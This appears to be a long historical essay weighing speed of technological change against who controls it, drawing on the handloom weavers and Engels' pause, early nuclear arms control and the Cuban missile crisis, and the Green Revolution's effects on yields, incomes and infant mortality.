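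The people who best understood the problem had little say in the decision. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and workers could not legally bargain collectively until 1824. Meanwhile, factory owners agreed not to hire people who had quit other local employers, and the government did nothing to stop them. When perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester in August 1819 to demand political reform, the authorities broke up the meeting by force in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

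### Engels' pause

The weavers were an extreme case, but average wages also lagged behind output per worker. Allen (2009) called this lag *Engels' pause*, after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described industrialists growing rich while their workers remained poor. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46%, while the average real wage (adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

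| Period | Growth in output per worker (% a year) | Growth in real wage (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

Allen's explanation relies on investment instead of politics. New technology increased the demand for machines and buildings, which raised profits from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40% by the mid-nineteenth. Business owners saved and invested part of those profits. Once the stock of capital had caught up with what the technology required, wages rose along with output.

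The average also hides large differences between workers. In his later survey, Allen attributes the flat average to competition between factories and hand producers, in which some workers lost while others gained. Building labourers in Lancashire earned about as much as handloom weavers around 1770, but three to four times as much by the middle of the nineteenth century.

The length and depth of the pause remain disputed. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculates the 46% as 39%, using the growth estimates that he and Knick Harley published in 1992 and that Allen had also used. From newer data, he calculates that between 1770 and 1820 output per worker rose by only 15.9% and the real wage by 11.6%. The gap between the two is small, and Crafts considers it less important than the slow growth of both.

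Crafts also disputes the idea that income shifted heavily from workers to owners. The price of British manufactures such as cotton cloth fell much faster than the price of what workers bought, so a week's wage bought more and more of the goods British workers made, but not much more food or housing. Measured against the prices of what they produced, workers' pay roughly kept up with productivity, and on his figures labour's share of national income rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. Profits grew mainly at the expense of landowners. He adds that population grew 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820. On the pattern of earlier centuries, growth that fast would have cut real wages by about a quarter, so even a small rise was an achievement.

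Other historians think wages did better still. Most wage series are weakened by the fact that nobody knows how many days a year labourers worked. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, avoid this problem by using payments to people hired by the year, and find that the older series understate incomes during the Industrial Revolution. According to Crafts, their estimates imply a rise of 35% between 1780 and 1840, which would mean there was almost no pause in wage growth, though he sees no good reason to prefer them to the older figures. Whatever happened to the national average, handloom wages collapsed, which Acemoglu and Johnson call "incontrovertible".

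### Fast change in a slow economy

National statistics are a poor guide to whether change is too fast for the people it affects. The Crafts–Harley estimates put the growth of output per worker at 0.38% a year between 1780 and 1830, a rate at which it would take about 180 years to double. If the speed argument concerned the growth of the whole economy, the weavers would be a serious counterexample, since one of the slowest industrial transitions on record ruined a trade that had employed hundreds of thousands of people. But the number of power looms competing with them doubled in less than four years. This barely affected the national figure because cotton made up only about 1% of the British economy in the early 1780s and 7–8% by 1811–13.

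The speed of change within the trade does not fully explain what happened to the weavers either, because spinning had changed at least as fast. The labour needed to spin a pound of cotton fell by more than 99% in the 35 years after 1760, under governments just as unrepresentative as those the weavers faced. But mechanised spinning created a boom in weaving that employed many of the people it displaced, while the weavers had no comparable source of new work. Allen argues, however, that the spinning machines put large numbers of women out of work, because women across rural England had spun at home, and that farm labourers' families became poorer without those earnings. The machines may have harmed these women as much as the power loom harmed the weavers. They did much less harm to people who could get weaving jobs, which suggests that the supply of other work mattered as much as the speed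 of the machines.

Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on who decided how the technology was used. In their book *Power and Progress* (2023) and in the later paper, they argue that workers share the gains from a technology only if it creates new tasks for people as well as replacing them, and if workers have enough political and bargaining power to claim a share. Both conditions were largely missing in the early cotton industry. After about 1850, railways and heavy industry created new kinds of job, the vote spread, unions gained the power to negotiate, and factories could no longer employ very young children. Acemoglu and Johnson insist that the earlier harshness was a choice, since owners could have run modern factories with shorter hours and better conditions.

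The chronology supports part of this thesis. Between 1830 and 1860 real wages were already growing by 0.86% a year, but most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867, and unions did not gain secure legal status until the 1870s. Those reforms cannot have started the rise in wages, though they may help explain why wages outpaced output after 1860. New jobs and Allen's accumulation of capital fit the timing of the turning point better. Factory law is stronger evidence for the control argument. In 1833, while machinery was spreading faster than ever, Parliament banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and appointed inspectors to enforce the law. Britain could therefore stop some of the factory owners' worst practices without slowing the spread of machinery.

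It is less clear how much political power would have helped the handloom weavers. If they had won their minimum wage in 1808, hand-woven cloth would have stayed expensive, and by Allen's reasoning expensive hand weaving made slow power looms profitable. The law might have protected weavers' incomes for a few years while speeding up their replacement. A tax on power looms would have slowed the change. The extra time would have been valuable because employment in cotton factories grew from 126,000 in 1820 to 331,000 in 1850. But buyers would have waited longer for cheap cloth, and foreign competitors might have taken part of a trade that supplied 42% of British exports in 1814–16. Instead of delay, weavers with more influence could have asked for compensation funded by the gains from the machines.

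Any of these policies would have needed a government willing to impose it on mill owners. Shehu and Germain (2025), in *Karl Polanyi and critical IPE*, argue that scholars of international political economy have neglected Polanyi's concern with the rate of change. They treat the state as the main place where social groups fight over that rate, and they want to apply the idea to current technological change and the rise of nationalism. CIPS's summary of the argument, *The Rate of Change and the Role of the State*, describes both rich and poor groups turning to the state for protection from markets. Handloom weavers and mill owners both did so, and the state protected the mill owners.

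The damage was temporary for Britain as a whole but mostly permanent for the weavers. Most historians agree that British real wages grew steadily from the middle or late 1830s. By then, someone who had started weaving at twenty in 1800, near the height of the golden age, was approaching sixty.

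## Nuclear weapons from 1938 to 1962

Nuclear weapons went from a laboratory discovery to the destruction of two cities in less than seven years, while the power loom took more than forty to get from Cartwright's patent to weaving most British cotton cloth. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium atoms, a process physicists soon called fission. Within weeks, they realised that one split might set off others in a chain reaction and release enormous energy. The first bomb exploded in a test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. American crews bombed Hiroshima three weeks later, and Nagasaki three days after that.

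The table lists the weapons alongside the attempts to control them. Most of the dates come from *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the early control plans.

| Date | Weapons | Attempts at control |
|---|---|---|
| December 1938 | Discovery of fission | – |
| 1939–1940 | Early bomb research, first in Britain | Physicists try to keep results secret |
| Late 1941 | Roosevelt approves an American bomb programme | – |
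| 1944 | – | Niels Bohr warns Churchill and Roosevelt of an arms race |
| July–August 1945 | First test; Hiroshima and Nagasaki; Stalin orders a crash programme | – |
| March–December 1946 | American production continues | Acheson–Lilienthal report, Baruch Plan, Soviet counterproposal, failure of the talks |
| August 1949 | First Soviet test | – |
| November 1952 | First American hydrogen bomb test | – |
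| November 1955 | Soviet hydrogen bomb test | – |
| August 1957 | First test of an intercontinental missile | – |
| October 1962 | Cuban missile crisis | – |
| 1963 | – | Washington–Moscow hotline; partial test ban |

The number of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. On those rough figures, it doubled about every ten months until 1949 and about every eighteen months afterwards, so the percentage growth rate fell. Rivalry between governments did create a feedback. The Soviet test of 1949 prompted the United States to develop the hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union followed. But owning bombs did not make it much easier to invent better ones, so the arms race was a weaker example of self-accelerating change than population growth.

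### A jump of seven thousand years

Explosives improved very slowly before 1945. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same work as one kilogram of it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that this rating rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and that the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) compares this jump with others by calculating how many years ahead of the previous trend each one was. For example, if a record stood at 600, had been rising by 2 a year and reached 800 five years later, it made 100 years of progress in five, which put it 95 years ahead. The atomic bomb was about 7,000 years ahead. Across 38 technological trends, only ten events were clearly more than a century ahead. They also include the first transatlantic telegraph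 cable, about 2,100 years ahead in the speed of short messages, and the first nonstop transatlantic flight, about 350 years ahead in the speed of crossing.

Even ten is a high count, because the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. They treat their results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey with looser criteria, reports "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies.

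The figure of 7,000 years also depends on measuring explosive energy per unit of weight. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that an early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 money, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,400. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out a conventional bomb's other parts, but it gives no sign of a jump in explosive power per dollar. Hundreds of American bombers had already killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo with incendiary bombs in one night in March 1945, and the atomic bomb let a single aircraft cause destruction on that scale.

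Physicists foresaw the bomb from theory, although nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend in explosives. The first stage of the response, noticing the problem, was therefore unusually fast.

### Secrecy and the plans for control

Physicists first tried to keep their research secret. Early in 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, asked colleagues in America and Europe not to publish experiments that might help someone build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published theirs anyway that spring. American journals began to hold back such papers in 1940, and in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin that their sudden disappearance pointed to a secret weapons project.

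The American government later published a good deal itself. On 12 August 1945 it released the Smyth Report, an official account of how the bomb worked and how the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme, had built it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and was normally strict about secrecy, supported publication because he wanted to justify the project's cost and set limits on what people could reveal about atomic energy. He also wrongly believed that the report would be of little use to the Soviet Union. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian. Soviet officials also compared the report's two editions and noticed that the second lacked a passage, cut by Groves, about a by-product that unexpectedly suppressed the reaction in American reactors.

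The Danish physicist Niels Bohr recommended openness instead. In 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was finished and to begin negotiating international control. Bohr thought he had made an impression when he met Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mainly wondered whether Bohr was a security risk. That September two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years, which was nearly right.

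The most detailed plan was the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, which a group of consultants including J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote for the State Department. They thought inspectors alone could not police a nuclear industry in national hands, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own the world's uranium mines and run every activity with a military use. National governments could operate power stations with "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could turn into bombs. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no single country would be left with all of them if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

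President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier acceptable to Congress, to present an American plan. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's proposal. He kept the authority but reduced its role, and he added guaranteed punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. His plan also began with a survey of Soviet uranium, before the Americans had to reveal anything comparable. Five days after Baruch's speech in June, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed reversing the order, so that governments would first ban the bomb and destroy all existing ones within three months, then discuss how to enforce the ban. In December the United Nations commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but a Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from taking effect.

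### Whether time or trust was missing

Baruch's speech came only ten months after Hiroshima, which is quick for a proposal to put a whole industry under international ownership. The negotiators did not run out of time either, since the talks failed 32 months before the Soviet Union's first nuclear test. But according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed the least inclination to change its position in six months of debate.

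The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed mainly about who should take the first risk. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the Baruch Plan to a card game in which the Soviet Union had to show its only two cards before the Americans decided whether to go on playing. Those cards were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. Gromyko's plan asked the United States to give up its bombs first and trust that inspection would follow. Zaidi and Dafoe identify a deeper obstacle. Inspections thorough enough to assure the Americans that the Soviet Union had no secret programme would also have shown them what to target. Longer negotiations could have improved the wording of a treaty without removing that problem.

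Trust may not have been enough for an agreement either. The historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, uses cables from Stalin's files to show that the Soviet position shifted slightly in November 1946, when Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies. Holloway doubts that Stalin wanted an agreement, since in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, and he also hoped to deny the Americans any political gain from theirs. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

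Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. They think only very different circumstances could have produced an agreement, such as equal military power or a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior position. They do not include more time for negotiation among these circumstances. Time did have one indirect effect that runs against the speed argument, because many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for a decade or more and so felt little pressure to bargain it away. If they had believed Bush and Conant's forecast, they would have had a stronger reason to hurry.

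### Four years of monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its elected government had deliberately used two of them in 1945, killing more than 100,000 people. Scientists on the project had warned about the consequences before the first test, so the bombings were not simply the result of a failure to notice the danger in time. The United States did not use its monopoly to conquer or govern the Soviet Union, although some Americans, including several generals, favoured preventive war while the monopoly lasted. A listener recalled that even Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and peace campaigner, had argued in a speech for attacking the Soviet Union before it got the bomb.

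Zaidi and Dafoe attribute American restraint partly to public opinion. Americans were tired of war and wanted their soldiers home, and many politicians thought an unprovoked attack would violate the country's principles. An attack would also probably have led to a Soviet invasion of western Europe, which the reduced American army could not have stopped. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947. The monopoly was also less useful in diplomacy than American officials had hoped, and Secretary of State James Byrnes became more willing to cooperate after he found that the bomb was not helping him negotiate with the Soviets.

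Another reason was complacency. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to a car, and many officials opposed even a programme to detect Soviet tests. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that good information about Soviet progress might have triggered a war. If so, American slowness to recognise that progress may have helped keep the peace, because those who wanted to attack never had a clear deadline.

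These years give the control argument some support, since a government answerable to a war-weary public acted differently than some of its generals would have. But we cannot tell how much of this was due to good intentions and how much to a shortage of bombs and a mistaken belief that there was plenty of time. The case is also weak evidence of what a leader with a larger and more secure advantage would do.

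### Von Neumann on running out of room

In *Can We Survive Technology?*, published in *Fortune* in June 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann gave an early general account of why accelerating technology had become dangerous. He was then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. According to the magazine's note on him, the MANIAC, a computer he had created, had played a key part in building the hydrogen bomb.

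Von Neumann argued that the industrial revolution had provided more energy, better control of machines and people, and faster communication, and that for most of two centuries these had mainly made events larger rather than faster. He reasoned that human reaction times, habits and other features of body and mind determine how long most activities take, so people used the extra speed to do things over a wider area in about the same time.

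For example, a government that needs an answer from its provinces within ten days can govern out to 250 kilometres if its messengers travel 50 kilometres a day, taking five days each way. At 500 kilometres a day, it can govern out to 2,500 kilometres, and officials still have ten days to think. At 4,000 kilometres a day, it can reach any place on Earth, because none is more than about 20,000 kilometres away. Even faster messengers can't extend its reach, so they can only shorten the ten days.

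Von Neumann believed the world had nearly reached that limit. Expansion into new territory had acted as a safety factor by relieving the tensions that technology caused, but now, he wrote, "we are running out of room." He said little about the people already living in the places that industrial countries expanded into. He saw the first clear signs of the limit in war. By 1940 even the larger countries of western Europe were too small to survive a major defeat, and only Russia had enough territory to retreat and recover.

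Nuclear weapons left even less time to respond. An admiral in the First World War could supposedly have lost the British Empire in an afternoon, but his fleet was at least fairly safe from surprise inventions. Now, von Neumann wrote, even a minor invention or feint might decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure. He argued similarly in a shorter article, *Defense in Atomic War*, that an army that knows how to counter each of an enemy's fifty tricks is still in danger unless it can do so almost as soon as they appear.

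He nevertheless rejected banning dangerous technologies. He argued that the parts of science and technology depend on one another so closely that, in the long run, a ban on one part would work only if all progress stopped. Useful and harmful techniques also lie too close together to separate. Military secrecy was an attempt to separate them, and he thought it lasted perhaps five years. That can be long enough to win a military advantage, but a ban would have to last indefinitely. Anyone who broke the ban would gain an advantage over those who kept it, so a world authority would have to enforce it. A world able to create such an authority would already have solved its international problems. Most important, he thought, industrial civilisation valued invention too highly to accept the restraint unless the feared disasters had already happened.

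The Baruch Plan supports von Neumann's point about enforcement, and so does the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, which it secretly expanded after signing a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. But von Neumann overlooked narrower agreements that need no world authority. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Governments could detect such tests from a distance, so no country had to admit foreign inspectors. The treaty came 19 years after Bohr's warning and did not slow the growth of the arsenals, since underground testing continued. But it shows that governments can restrict one use of a technology without ending all progress.

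Von Neumann's forecasts were mixed. He noted that carbon dioxide from burning coal and oil might already have warmed the world, which was perceptive for 1955. He also thought energy might be free within a few decades and that governments would deliberately control the climate, perhaps as a weapon. He expected the general crisis to grow far worse by 1980, but declined to predict whether it would lead to war.

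His remedy was a long sequence of small, correct decisions, made with "patience, flexibility, intelligence". He would have preferred to abolish war, but doubted that fear of destruction would be enough to end it. He expected people to come through, as they had before, "after varying amounts of trouble". His remedy fits awkwardly with his diagnosis, because if a weapon can decide a war before anyone devises a countermeasure, patient day-to-day judgement can help only before the attack.

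### The missile crisis in thirty-one hours

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile. Grace calculates that the missile cut the minimum time for a weapon to travel between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Weapons had no more area to cover, so extra speed now shortened the time events took, as von Neumann had feared. Grace adds that, unlike the bomb, this jump was foreseeable to anyone following rocket speeds, because a ballistic missile must be extremely fast to cross an ocean.

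Five years later the Soviet Union secretly began to install shorter-range nuclear missiles in Cuba. An American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October 1962, and President Kennedy learned of them two days later. He and a small group of advisers, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, debated for six days what to do before he announced a naval blockade. The crisis ended on 28 October, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

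*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, includes the Cuban missile crisis in a thought experiment that compresses the century from 1925 into a decade. In this version, the first atomic test comes around 200 days after the discovery of fission. The missile crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such a pace would have led to different decisions. Their main evidence comes from *Thirteen Days* (1969), in which Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, wrote that if the administration had had to decide in twenty-four hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far greater risks".

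Other evidence supports his claim about the first days. The president secretly recorded many of the meetings, and on the first day he said the United States would certainly have to destroy the missiles. In the Christian Science Monitor's *Fifty years after Cuban missile crisis* (2012), the political scientist Graham Allison reports that Robert Kennedy had no doubt his brother would have chosen an air strike and then an invasion if forced to decide within 48 hours. Robert Kennedy's papers include a draft speech announcing that the air force had already attacked.

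The Americans did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba also had about 100 smaller, battlefield nuclear weapons. Allison thinks the Soviet commander would almost certainly have used them against an invasion. That may be too confident, because Moscow had ordered him not to use them without permission. But an invasion would have made that order much harder to enforce. Kennedy therefore seems to have avoided a far more dangerous choice because he had the extra days.

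*Thirteen Days* needs some caution as a source. *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) traces a lasting "heroic" picture of Robert Kennedy's role to this memoir. He did argue against a surprise attack, and a review in The New York Review of Books quotes him as saying that his brother would not be "the Tojo of the 1960s", a reference to Japan's prime minister at the time of Pearl Harbor. But on the recording of the first day, he asked whether the government could find a pretext for invading. In the memoir, he tells the Soviet ambassador that there could be no deal over American missiles in Turkey, but Allison describes Kennedy's assurance that those missiles would be gone within six months as a "secret sweetener" to the settlement.

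Time does not seem to have been enough. Robert Kennedy wrote that "more than time is necessary" and stressed the value of open disagreement. President Kennedy had almost three months to consider the plan for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in April 1961, far longer than he had during the missile crisis. But his advisers were virtually unanimous, nobody pressed the case against the plan, and the invasion failed. In 1962 the military chiefs used the extra days to refine their plans for an air strike. On 27 October they still recommended one, with an invasion to follow. After Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw, one senior officer suggested attacking the next day anyway. Robert Kennedy later said that if any of six members of the committee had been president, the world might have blown up. His evidence therefore supports the control argument about as well as it supports the speed argument.

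More days also gave more opportunity for accidents. On 27 October, the twelfth day, a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. The committee agreed almost unanimously to bomb the missile batteries the next morning, but the president asked for confirmation that the plane had been shot down and sent another letter to Khrushchev instead. Meanwhile, Soviet crews were working day and night to finish the launch sites. The six days of secret debate probably reduced the risk, because they allowed Kennedy to change his mind while neither side was making public threats. The following days, however, exposed both sides to new dangers before they reached a settlement, as the exposure argument predicts.

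### False alarms and the time to check them

Some of those dangers left people only minutes to act. On the night of 25 October, a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, which was in fact a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots had heard that there would be no drills, so they assumed war had begun. After a call to Minnesota revealed the mistake, an officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

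On 27 October American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its captain apparently thought war might have started and considered firing a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, talked him out of it. Crew members told this story decades later, and their accounts differ on how close the captain came. Two years before the crisis, American radar in Greenland had registered the rising moon as a massive missile attack. Officers doubted the warning partly because Khrushchev was in New York, where he was unlikely to be if he had ordered an attack.

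In each case someone had information that the alarm system lacked, and just enough time to use it. A bomber that takes 14 hours to arrive leaves time to telephone other bases, check other instruments and look for the attacking aircraft. A missile that arrives in 24 minutes leaves time for perhaps one or two of these checks. Speed of operation is dangerous here regardless of who is in charge, because a cautious officer has no more time than a reckless one. The outcome still depended on the officer's caution, and nobody can say how many others would have acted the same way.

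MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the compressed century would bring more than one nuclear close call a year. The total number of close calls would stay the same, but they would happen closer together. Suppose a century contains twelve, each with a 2% chance of leading to nuclear war. The total risk is about 22%, whether they happen over a hundred years or ten. If haste raises the risk of each one to 4%, the total rises to about 39%. The speed argument therefore depends on whether shorter deadlines lead to worse decisions, and the first days of the missile crisis are good evidence that they can. If the danger came from a constant yearly risk, such as random equipment failure, ten years would carry less total risk than a hundred.

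After the crisis, the two governments tried to shorten their response time. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October had taken about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. In June 1963 they agreed to install a direct teletype line, the hotline, which let messages arrive within minutes but did not change the speed of the missiles.

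## High-yield wheat and rice, and the cost of delay

From the 1960s, new high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice, and later of other crops, spread through poor countries in what became known as the Green Revolution. It is the strongest historical case for speed, because the fast-moving technology was itself the response to a danger. A few extra days probably kept Kennedy from ordering an attack on Cuba, but waiting a few more years for the new crops would have prolonged hunger in South Asia.

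### Shorter plants and more grain

In 1943 Mexico imported more than half of its wheat, and its government asked the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, for help. The American plant scientist Norman Borlaug worked on the wheat programme almost from the start. In his Nobel Peace Prize lecture, *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity*, Borlaug (1970) explains that the team bred two generations of wheat a year instead of one to save time. They sowed the first near sea level in northern Mexico in autumn, as the days shortened, and the second in the highlands far to the south in summer. By accident, this also produced wheat that did not depend on a particular day length and could grow at many latitudes. Borlaug thought that without this accident, high-yield wheat would have reached India and Pakistan many years later. The team also gave farmers the best variety available each year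 rather than waiting for a perfect one.

As Mexican farmers used more fertiliser, yields reached 4.5 tonnes per hectare, and the tall plants began to fall over under the weight of their grain. In 1954 the breeders started crossing them with Norin 10, an extremely short wheat from Japan. The resulting "semi-dwarf" plants put more of their energy into grain and less into stalks and leaves, and their short, stiff straw held up a heavy head. Under ideal conditions they could yield nine tonnes per hectare. Each kilogram of nitrogen fertiliser added about 10 kilograms of grain with the old varieties and 20 to 25 with the new ones.

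Rice breeders used the same idea at the International Rice Research Institute, which opened in the Philippines in 1960. In 1962 they crossed a tall Indonesian rice with a short one from Taiwan to create IR8, the first rice of the new type to spread widely. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) reports that the institute made over 2,500 crosses a year in its early period, while India's whole national rice programme had been making a few dozen.

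Breeders used the new varieties to develop better ones, but larger harvests did little to speed up breeding. The Green Revolution is therefore evidence more about how quickly a technology can spread than about self-accelerating change.

### The harvests and the famine forecasts

In *Famine 1975!* (1967), the agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a former diplomat, predicted famine across poor countries within a decade. They recommended that the United States send no food to India, which they considered beyond saving. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. These forecasts had some basis, since the Indian monsoon had failed in 1965 and 1966 and the country was relying on American grain.

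By then India and Pakistan had already begun to respond. They started testing the Mexican wheats in 1963, and in 1965 India imported 250 tons of seed for farm trials and Pakistan imported 350. India bought another 18,000 tons in 1966, and Pakistan bought 42,000 tons in 1967. Borlaug estimated that these purchases brought the benefits forward by three to five years. In the 1969–70 season, farmers planted Mexican varieties or their descendants on 55% of Pakistan's wheat land and 35% of India's.

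| Harvest | India, wheat (million tons) | Pakistan, wheat (million tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 12.3 | 4.6 |
| 1968 | 16.5 | 6.7 |
| 1969 | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| 1970 | 20.0 | 8.4 |

From 1965 to 1970, output rose by 63% in India and 83% in Pakistan. The 1965 harvest had set a record in both countries, so the comparison does not exaggerate the gains by starting from a bad year. West Pakistan first grew enough wheat for itself in 1968, the year Ehrlich's book appeared. In Mexico, where the work had started much earlier, the average yield rose from 750 kilograms per hectare to almost 3,000 in 26 years.

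Famine on the scale that Ehrlich and the Paddocks expected never came. This does not show that the new seeds prevented it, because American grain also helped India through the drought years, and the forecasts may have been wrong anyway. The World Food Prize, which Borlaug founded, promotes an estimate that his approach saved a billion people from starvation. Nobody can count the victims of famines that did not happen, so that figure deserves little weight. Comparisons between crops and between countries provide better evidence.

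### What a ten-year delay would have cost

Countries that adopted new seeds quickly may also have had better governments, which would exaggerate the seeds' apparent effect. Gollin and his co-authors avoid this problem by using the dates on which international research centres first released a high-yielding variety of each crop. The centres made their seeds available to all developing countries at almost the same time, so no single country chose the date. They released varieties of wheat, rice and maize first, in the mid-1960s. Varieties of sorghum, millet and barley followed only in the 1980s, and those of most root crops even later, mainly because breeders knew less about these crops.

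The first stage of the analysis compares crops within the same country and year, which removes the effects of weather, mechanisation and anything else that affected all crops alike. Before release, yields of the improved crops followed the same trend as those of the other crops. Relative to the other crops, they were 9% higher ten years after release and 75% higher after forty years.

The second stage compares countries according to what they grew before 1965. Suppose wheat made up 60% of one country's harvest and 10% of another's. If new varieties raised wheat yields by half, the first country's harvest would grow by 30% and the second's by only 5%, regardless of how well either was governed. Gollin and colleagues then test whether countries with larger predicted gains later became richer.

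"Two Blades of Grass," a 2021 paper by Douglas Gollin, Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Wingender, estimates that high-yield varieties raised food-crop yields in developing countries by 44% between 1965 and 2010. It also estimates that a ten-year delay to the Green Revolution would have left average income per person in those countries 17% lower in 2010, with a cumulative loss of about $83 trillion, roughly a year of the whole world's output. Much of this loss would have been outside farming, because higher yields let workers move from farms into manufacturing, where each worker usually produces more.

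The delay would also have added 223 million people to the developing world's population, because higher incomes led parents to have fewer children. Borlaug had feared that the new seeds provided only a "breathing space" of about three decades, which population growth would use up unless people restrained it. The estimate instead supports Kremer's account of why population growth slowed.

The crop comparison is more convincing than the national one. Many rice- and wheat-growing countries were in Asia, where some governments also expanded manufacturing and exports after 1965. Similar growth before then would not rule out a later advantage unrelated to seeds. The $83 trillion estimate could therefore be much too high, although even a tenth of it would be several orders of magnitude more than the research cost.

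Evidence on infant deaths shows more directly what delay would have meant. UC San Diego's *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World* summarises a study of more than 600,000 children in 37 countries, which related their survival to the spread of modern crop varieties. The varieties reduced infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points, from a baseline of about 18%, and poor households benefited most. By 2000 this meant 3 to 6 million fewer infant deaths a year. Tel Aviv University's *TAU Co-Study* attributes a quarter to a half of the fall in infant mortality since 1960 to these varieties.

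If the number of deaths avoided each year rose in a straight line from zero in 1965 to that level in 2000, a ten-year delay would have led to about 26 to 51 million more infant deaths by 2000. This is a rough calculation, and districts that received new seeds early may also have received roads and clinics early. But even a small fraction of that number would be a very large loss of life from the delay.

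### Who gained, and what the harvests used up

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that more food does not necessarily prevent famine. People starve when they lose the ability to obtain food through their own crops, wages, trade or public relief, and he argued that this can happen even when food is plentiful. He estimated that about three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, although the food supply was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years and was higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending and panic buying had pushed the price of rice far beyond what farm labourers could pay.

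Sen's argument is a form of the control argument, since he thought famine depended more on wages, prices and government relief than on technology. Borlaug partly agreed. He said that even if poor countries grew enough grain to end hunger, getting it to people with little or no purchasing power would remain an "unsolved social-economic problem." But a larger harvest can also increase purchasing power by lowering the price of grain and creating work in the fields, so the new seeds could improve people's ability to obtain food, which Sen considered decisive. The fall in infant deaths among poor households suggests that they did.

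The first gains were uneven. In 1970 Borlaug admitted that nearly all the extra grain came from irrigated land, and that even there many farmers had not adopted the seeds. Regions that depended on millet, sorghum or cassava, including much of Africa, gained little for decades. *India's Green Revolution* (Frankel 1971) found that in five Indian districts, farmers with enough land and money to invest in wells and machinery gained most, while many tenants gained little. Later evidence is more favourable. *The Green Revolution Reconsidered* (Hazell and Ramasamy 1991), a study of rice villages in southern India over about ten years, found that small farmers had largely caught up with bigger ones in planting the new varieties.

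The contrast with the handloom weavers supports the control argument, because fast change did less harm when the people whose work it changed could own the new technology and profit from it. Power looms took more than thirty years to go from weaving 1% of British cotton cloth to 95%, while the new wheat covered more than half of Pakistan's wheat land within about five. Mill owners owned the power looms, and weavers could only compete with them. The research centres gave their seeds away, and a farmer could save some of the harvest to plant or share with neighbours. Governments in India and Pakistan also supported grain prices and provided credit for fertiliser. According to Borlaug, a farmer who planted the new wheat and followed the recommended methods earned $162 per hectare instead of $37.

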